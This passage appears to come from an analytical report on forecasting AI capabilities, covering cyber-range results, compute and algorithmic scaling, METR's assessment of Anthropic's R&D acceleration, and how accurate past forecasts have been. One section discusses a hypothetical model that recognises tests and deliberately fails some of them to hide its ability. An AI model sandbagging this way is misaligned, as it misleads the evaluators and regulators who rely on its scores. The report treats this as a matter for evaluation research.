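Because models can now do nearly all the short tasks, AISI has moved to *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model must break into from start to finish. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described its hardest range, which had stronger defences than earlier ones and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity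 test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

A forecaster can't fit a line through a score of 0% followed by a score of 100%, because the log-odds of both are infinite. On an earlier range, AISI avoided this by counting how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed.

It is also unclear how dangerous a model is if it can solve a cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists ways the Zero Energy range differed from a real network: it had no human defenders or real users, AISI had to turn off some protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he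 thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

### From the benchmark to the workplace

The best data on how benchmarks compare with real work concern AI research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam bases his argument on the gap described earlier. Time horizons converted from index scores are 33 times as long as those on real research tasks at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. If time horizons on real tasks doubled every 131 days, as they do on METR's benchmark, a 33-fold gap would put them about 22 months behind. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

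The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam's 16 minutes for OpenAI is higher than the figure OpenAI reports, because Naam corrected for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The earlier calculation from OpenAI's own success rates also gave about 16 minutes, but it extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the data. If specialists are ten times faster than the workers METR timed, that leaves a factor of three or four of the gap for other causes, such as unclear instructions and results that no program can check.

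The change over time is harder to interpret than the gap. METR gives each model the same tasks, but researchers at a company choose which tasks to delegate. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If researchers give better models harder work of the same length, the success rate will understate the improvement.

A single average also combines results from different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

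OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a time horizon of 16 minutes, because the intern works under human direction and the time horizon measures unaided success. If the worry is that AI will speed up research, a threshold based on 80% unaided success would be reached too late, because people will direct the agents and discard their failures. Unaided reliability is closer to the right measure if the worry is an AI system operating without any human help.

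AI-assisted hacking caused serious harm while models' time horizons were still short. Peters cites Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work in a state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described an unskilled criminal who used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations. People directed both campaigns, so a threshold based only on unaided attacks would not have covered them.

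### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, argues that METR's measure does not address reliability at all because it requires only 50% success. He points out that METR's chart has no data for 95% or 99% success.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR estimates that the best public models of early 2026 have a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. If the fitted curve holds at higher success rates, the same models would have a time horizon of about nine minutes at 95% and less than a minute at 99%. A company that wanted to replace an employee would care about the horizons at these higher rates.

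The usual reply is that an attacker can try again. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes a traditional imbalance in hacking, in which defenders must protect everything while attackers "need only succeed once" (CNAS, 2025). If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

But attempts at the same task aren't independent. In METR's data, a model's runs at one task usually all succeed or all fail, so an attacker who fails once against a network will often keep failing. Trying different networks works better. If a model can break into one network in ten but always fails on the rest, an attacker who tries 30 networks has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. Haigh's warning about "some share" of British networks describes this situation.

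Retrying also has drawbacks that the tests leave out. A failed attack can alert defenders, but nobody was monitoring AISI's range. Each new attempt to make a biological weapon takes fresh materials and more time, and adds to the risk of getting caught. The 50% time horizon is therefore a reasonable warning level for large-scale hacking of poorly defended targets. It is a worse guide to biological weapons or attacks on one well-guarded organisation, where Marcus's objection is stronger.

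### When the measured score is too low

Tests can also understate what a model can do if testers don't draw out its full ability, a process called *elicitation*. Elicitation depends largely on how much computing testers let the model use while it works. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens per task instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the trend Lyptus measured. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI researchers found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used, with no sign of levelling off.

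AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its time-horizon tests because, without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable from year to year but makes them a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 73 million tokens, 29 times the limit, and cost $168.

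A model can also change after the test. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second cyber range, but a later version solved it in three of ten attempts. The improvement came from further work on the same model, so there was no new release to plot on a chart. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

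Safeguards lower the score too. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. AISI tests models with their safeguards off, which shows a government what someone who stole the model could do with it, or what the public will be able to do once models that anyone can download catch up. In 2026, AISI measured the time they take to catch up at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models.

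The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and holds back. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those, so it scores 60%. With the slope and compute growth from the invented forecast earlier, it would appear to need ten times the compute, or another 17 months, to reach an 80% threshold that its ability already meets. Holding back also undermines the assumption behind simple tests, that a model that fails an easy task would fail a hard one.

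Models have become better at recognising tests. If newer models hold back more than older ones, the curve will flatten as their real ability rises, and the forecast date will move later even though the danger is getting closer. If every model held back by the same amount, the whole curve would be too low, and a forecaster could correct for it after finding the error once.

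## What makes the relation between compute and capability change?

Each year, developers get more capability out of the same amount of compute, so a curve fitted to last year's models overstates the compute next year's models will need to reach the same capability. Developers find better training methods, put more effort into post-training, and let trained models run longer on each task.

### Better training methods

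*Algorithmic progress* means getting the same performance from less compute or, as with Chinchilla, better performance from the same compute. Researchers measure its rate by comparing an older and a newer model with the same score. If the older model took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and the newer one, released two years later, took 10<sup>24</sup>, methods improved about 3.2-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress in 2025 was a sixfold improvement a year, with wide uncertainty. Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5-fold in the same year. They measured how much the time horizon lengthens with compute alone in families of models that share one training method, then attributed the rest of the historical growth to changes in methods. METR's staff saw more recent internal estimates from Anthropic in autumn 2026, but the company redacted them, so they aren't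 public.

Suppose a model first reaches a dangerous score at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the compute needed for that score falls threefold a year. Reaching the score would then take 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after one year and about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> after two. The first training run would be twice the size of Grok 4's, the largest Epoch AI knows of, but two years later a run about a fifth the size of Grok 4's would be enough. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year instead, it would be 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after two years.

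These rates come from abilities that models already have. Nobody can measure how quickly the compute needed for a score falls before any model has reached that score, so a forecaster has to assume that the compute needed for dangerous skills falls at the same rate as for ordinary ones.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks whose results can be checked, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns much less from each unit of compute than it does from predicting text, where it gets a correction on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right.

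When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition exam. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but each chart appears to cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while more time to think raised it from about 20% to 80%. In log-odds, that is a gain of about 0.7 for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning and 1.4 for each tenfold increase in thinking. At those rates, going from 20% to 80% would take about ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning, compared with a hundred times as much thinking.

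Developers could nevertheless scale up reinforcement learning at first without using much more compute overall, because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as text prediction, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. By July 2025, judging by a chart from xAI, Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for text prediction. From that point, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

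The error in a compute-based forecast therefore depends on when it is made. While reinforcement learning used little compute, ability rose much faster than total compute, so forecasts based on total compute predicted capabilities too late. Once reinforcement learning takes half of all compute, each further gain requires a large increase in the total, and a forecaster who extended the early gains would overestimate progress. Progress at Anthropic, at least, appears to have sped up in the year after autumn 2025, although someone making this calculation at the time might reasonably have expected AI progress to slow down.

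### Compute at run time

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. In the Lyptus hacking tests, raising one model's token budget fivefold more than tripled its time horizon. By a rough estimate, a thousandfold increase in run-time compute improves capability about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. If that holds for a dangerous skill, somebody with a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model could match a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP model by using a thousand times as much compute on each task. Few businesses would use that much for every customer, but an attacker might for one valuable target.

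The supply of run-time compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents also accounts for chip memory and the connections between chips.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their own models as the public does. If he is even roughly right, outsiders can learn little from a score on a test with an ordinary compute budget about what a developer can get from the same model.

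### When compute growth slows

Better methods can look like a free gift that arrives every year whatever happens to compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that researchers discover them by running experiments, which take compute too. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A:

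Y = F(A·C)

So doubling A is worth exactly as much as doubling C. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> · E<sup>λ</sup>

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. That ratio is steady only if A<sup>β</sup> grows as fast as E<sup>λ</sup>, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

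Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, so effective compute grows in proportion to total compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, F must be a power law over that period. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

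If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in the same year. If the growth rate of compute halves, and the growth rate of methods halves with it, compute grows 2.2-fold a year, methods improve 1.9-fold, and the time horizon takes 14 months to double. A forecaster who assumed that methods would keep improving at the old rate would expect it to double in under ten months.

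Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Methods stay the same within a family, so time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should follow a straight line, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation when each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level. Correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and training text raised this to 95%. But the points bent down slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The researchers don't regard the evidence as decisive.

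The projected delays in reaching one-month tasks, four years at 50% success and seven at 80%, are based on the assumption that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after OpenAI's spending forecasts end in 2030. The delay is longer at 80% because models are further from that milestone, so more of the progress toward it comes after growth has slowed.

In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, co-author Joel Becker suggested that money might become a tighter limit than electricity. Power and other physical constraints may be manageable until 2030, but even states can't raise their spending indefinitely.

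The projected delays depend on compute being the bottleneck in research. Adding human researchers to the model makes no difference as long as their number grows about as fast as compute. AI that does research would break this condition, because research labour could then grow much faster than the supply of chips. In July 2026 Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR about a new model for studying how AI may speed up AI research and whether that feedback could become self-sustaining.

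### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was already speeding up research there. A week later they published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

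The public case relies on the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, explains that this index follows Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The table gives several estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
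| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement on well-specified tasks | about 2 times |

The estimate in the last row uses all the evidence, including what METR couldn't publish. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the past pace.

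Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The first explanation would weaken the finding, and METR also lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons its own estimate could be too high.

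METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute still grew, but it would have had to grow faster than before to explain faster progress. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. In its main estimate, progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before. If the effects add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

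AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that this might change. METR saw no clear bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it has little confidence in that finding.

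Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and the estimates of algorithmic progress. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying a full account would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a road map" for going faster.

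The defence is plausible, but the public has to take the 80% figure on trust. METR's and Anthropic's researchers had the data and were still unsure how to fit it together, because much of it allowed several interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR judged catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

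### How much more productive are the researchers?

To double a company's overall progress, AI must speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each supplies about half, and compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve about three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
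2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't rise faster than before, research labour must increase by the square of that factor, which is four to nine.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra guesses about tenfold by now.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave this very little weight, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. An earlier survey, whose results METR (2026) published in May, gives another reason for caution. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the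 rise in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of past gaps between how productive people feel and how productive they are.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Step 2 of Cotra's argument is open to challenge, because Anthropic may have bought much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more compute to match. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

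software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for extra research compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

Tadepalli's explanation is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But steady fourfold growth would produce steady progress. The explanation requires compute for experiments to have risen faster than before, and the public figures don't separate this from other compute. AI's share also depends on whether indirect effects count, since Anthropic may have bought the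 extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also attribute much of the acceleration to rising inputs. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists compute, staff, data and capital among the inputs that have grown rapidly, and faster growth in any of them could steepen a trend line without any contribution from AI.

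Reasoning models apparently drove the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI measured, but their arrival can't by itself explain a further speed-up after October 2025. They first appeared in September 2024, well inside METR's baseline period.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. This doesn't refute METR, since the two companies may differ in their indexes and in how well they use AI. But it shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve faster, so the amount of AI-written code is a poor sign of acceleration. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains.

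### Which way a compute forecast errs

Suppose a developer can afford a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today and increases its compute fivefold a year. A forecaster has found that a dangerous ability needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with today's methods. How soon the developer reaches that ability depends heavily on how those methods change.

| What happens | Years until the developer has the ability |
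|---|---|
| Methods stop improving | 2.9 |
| Methods cut the compute needed threefold a year | 1.7 |
| Methods cut it sixfold a year | 1.4 |
| Overall progress runs at twice the speed of the threefold case | 0.9 |
| Growth in compute and in methods both run at half the speed of the threefold case | 3.4 |

The first row shows the forecast based only on compute. It predicts the capability too late in every case except the last, and the error grows as the curve ages. The error can also appear suddenly when developers find a new way to use compute that the models used to fit the curve lacked, as they did with reasoning models. Using more compute at run time increases the error further, because a determined user can get the capability from a model that falls short of the threshold in an ordinary test.

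A forecast that adds a steady rate of algorithmic progress gives the second or third row, and it can err in either direction. It is too late if AI is speeding up research, as METR believes, and too early if chips or money run short while experiments remain the bottleneck. Both could happen in turn, with a fast year or two before a slowdown from about 2028. In that case, a threshold one year away would be crossed before the slowdown begins, while one five years away might be delayed by several more years.

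If a rule applies above a fixed amount of compute, its limit will mostly err by becoming too high as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that just covers the dangerous ability today would miss a developer that reaches it two years later with a ninth of the compute. Regulators could lower the limit each year, but they would need to know how fast methods are improving now, which is among the figures that Anthropic redacted.

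## How accurate have past extrapolations been?

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check against what happened. The record is short, and most of it covers periods of a year or two. Some forecasters fit a line to past results and extend it, while others rely on judgement informed by a trend. These methods overlap more than the charts suggest, because choosing which line to extend also requires judgement.

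### Early forecasts of benchmark scores

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported benchmark results for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used them to project the scores of larger models. Most scores rose smoothly as loss fell, but arithmetic scores did not. Finnveden thought that if the trend held, a model trained with about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP might match the error rate of paid online workers on the benchmarks most like ordinary text prediction.

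That estimate soon became outdated because the training recipe changed. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been training their models on too little text. A reader of Finnveden's follow-up post, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, then overlaid the old and new loss curves and estimated by eye that 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would now achieve what would previously have taken 10<sup>27</sup>. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 100 is nearly three years of growth, so a date read off the old curve would have been about three years too late.

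In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned human forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022 and 21% in 2023. The actual scores were 50.3% and 69.6%, and Steinhardt had privately expected even slower progress than the forecasters did. Only the robustness benchmark improved more slowly than the forecasters predicted.

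Nearly all of the first year's gain on MATH came from a single Google model, Minerva. Forecasters in 2021 had almost no trend to extend, because every score so far lay on the flat bottom of the S-curve. *Superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events, had the same trouble in a 2022 tournament. They initially gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024, a level Minerva almost reached in the summer of 2022.

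Forecasts improved once there were more results to work from. In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU, a set of exam questions, and published his reasoning. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Most of the changes he expected to raise scores happened, though he forgot that bigger models would also be trained on more text. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Steinhardt ranked AI experts below both, and superforecasters lower still, but two benchmarks are weak evidence for a ranking.

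### What forecasters expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the newsletter AI Digest about how far AI would get in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes. The starting scores in the table include any records the model o3 set during the survey.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
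|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
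| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. In log-odds, the gain on Cybench was nearly twice what the median forecaster expected, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was about half what they expected. The larger miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking, the only dangerous capability among the benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes this miss partly to forecasters who judged by how hard the benchmark looked instead of extending its existing trend. Other forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

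Revenue was the biggest miss in dollar terms. The starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. It actually grew 4.8-fold.

The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. One such miss proves little, but Epoch AI cites another 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much models would help novices.

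Expert forecasts of the harm itself are almost impossible to score. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, a century would have a 22% chance of passing without such an epidemic, and it would take about 200 years without one to rule out that figure with 95% confidence.

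### The time-horizon trend against later measurements

METR's March 2025 report estimated a doubling time of seven months since 2019 and about 3.5 months for 2024–2025, though the shorter estimate rested on only a few models. The next table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon in February 2025 and compares them with METR's later estimates.

| Model | Seven-month doubling | 3.5-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
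|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 9.5 hours | about 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.8 hours | 14 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The seven-month line falls below METR's interval every time, while the 3.5-month line always falls inside it. The intervals are wide, and METR revised its tasks between measurements. Even so, after only 14 months, the seven-month line underestimated the April 2026 model by a factor of at least four. Choosing the faster line is easy in hindsight, but in March 2025 it meant trusting a handful of recent models over six years of data.

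On 14 January 2026, when the best AI model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, and the 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40. Cotra later explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the long-run growth rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but that the recent rate might be faster, which justified a higher median.

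Within a month, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By April, METR's interval for Mythos Preview included values above Cotra's 80th percentile. METR's January update had also changed the estimated doubling times. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, a 196-day doubling time gives about 22 hours by the end of 2026, 131 days gives about 44, and 89 days gives about 120. Cotra's median was therefore close to the projection from the slowest rate. In the February post, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours and doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

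### AI 2027 and its model

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier forecast in 2021 that covered the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that forecast as mostly right, though the post's writer volunteered on *AI 2027*. It lists three errors. US limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted never arrived.

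The group has graded *AI 2027* repeatedly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of the predicted level, according to Second Thoughts, which argues that the overall 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, not AI's usefulness.

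By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The group said its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no rise, though it wondered whether another measure would have been better. In the scenario, China also merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. In November the group judged that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This judgment covers one measure at one company, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier grades.

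Critics have concentrated on the model behind the scenario's dates. It projected the 80% time horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder". The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an ordinary exponential and about the same to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the times form a geometric series:

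4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A computational physicist who worked through the code in 2025 pointed this out. The physicist also reported that changing the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds left the most likely date for the superhuman coder at mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

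The physicist also objected that the evidence for this curve was a recent speed-up in a few data points, which a steeper straight line or a temporary jump would explain just as well. Many other curves also rise faster than an exponential. The original model treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was one of the most important inputs. Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, accepted some of the criticism, and a later version allowed for uncertainty in that figure.

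Events in 2025 could not settle the dispute. After nine months, the ordinary exponential gives a time horizon of 60 minutes and the accelerating curve gives 65, a difference much smaller than METR's measurement error. After three years they give 64 hours and about five working years. The real 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path in 2025, which therefore says almost nothing about which curve is right. (A chart the group had shared contained an error. Measured against that path, the real pace was only 0.66.)

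### Three years earlier after one report

AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version did, mainly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

The dates soon moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", meaning AI coding tools that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029 at that point. It moved to mid-2028 in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

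The August forecasts relied most on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is May 2028.

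Every input to this forecast is partly a guess. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of about 4, which would move the date to about September 2027. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of at most 1.2, which would move it to about May 2029, though METR thinks that figure is too low. Kokotajlo took some comfort from two other methods, based on time horizons and revenue, that gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

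Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's November assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

Everyone in the group now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would rather have such an AI and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without it. Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030. The group used several methods to reach its new dates.

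| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's *research taste* (skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the simulations with 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

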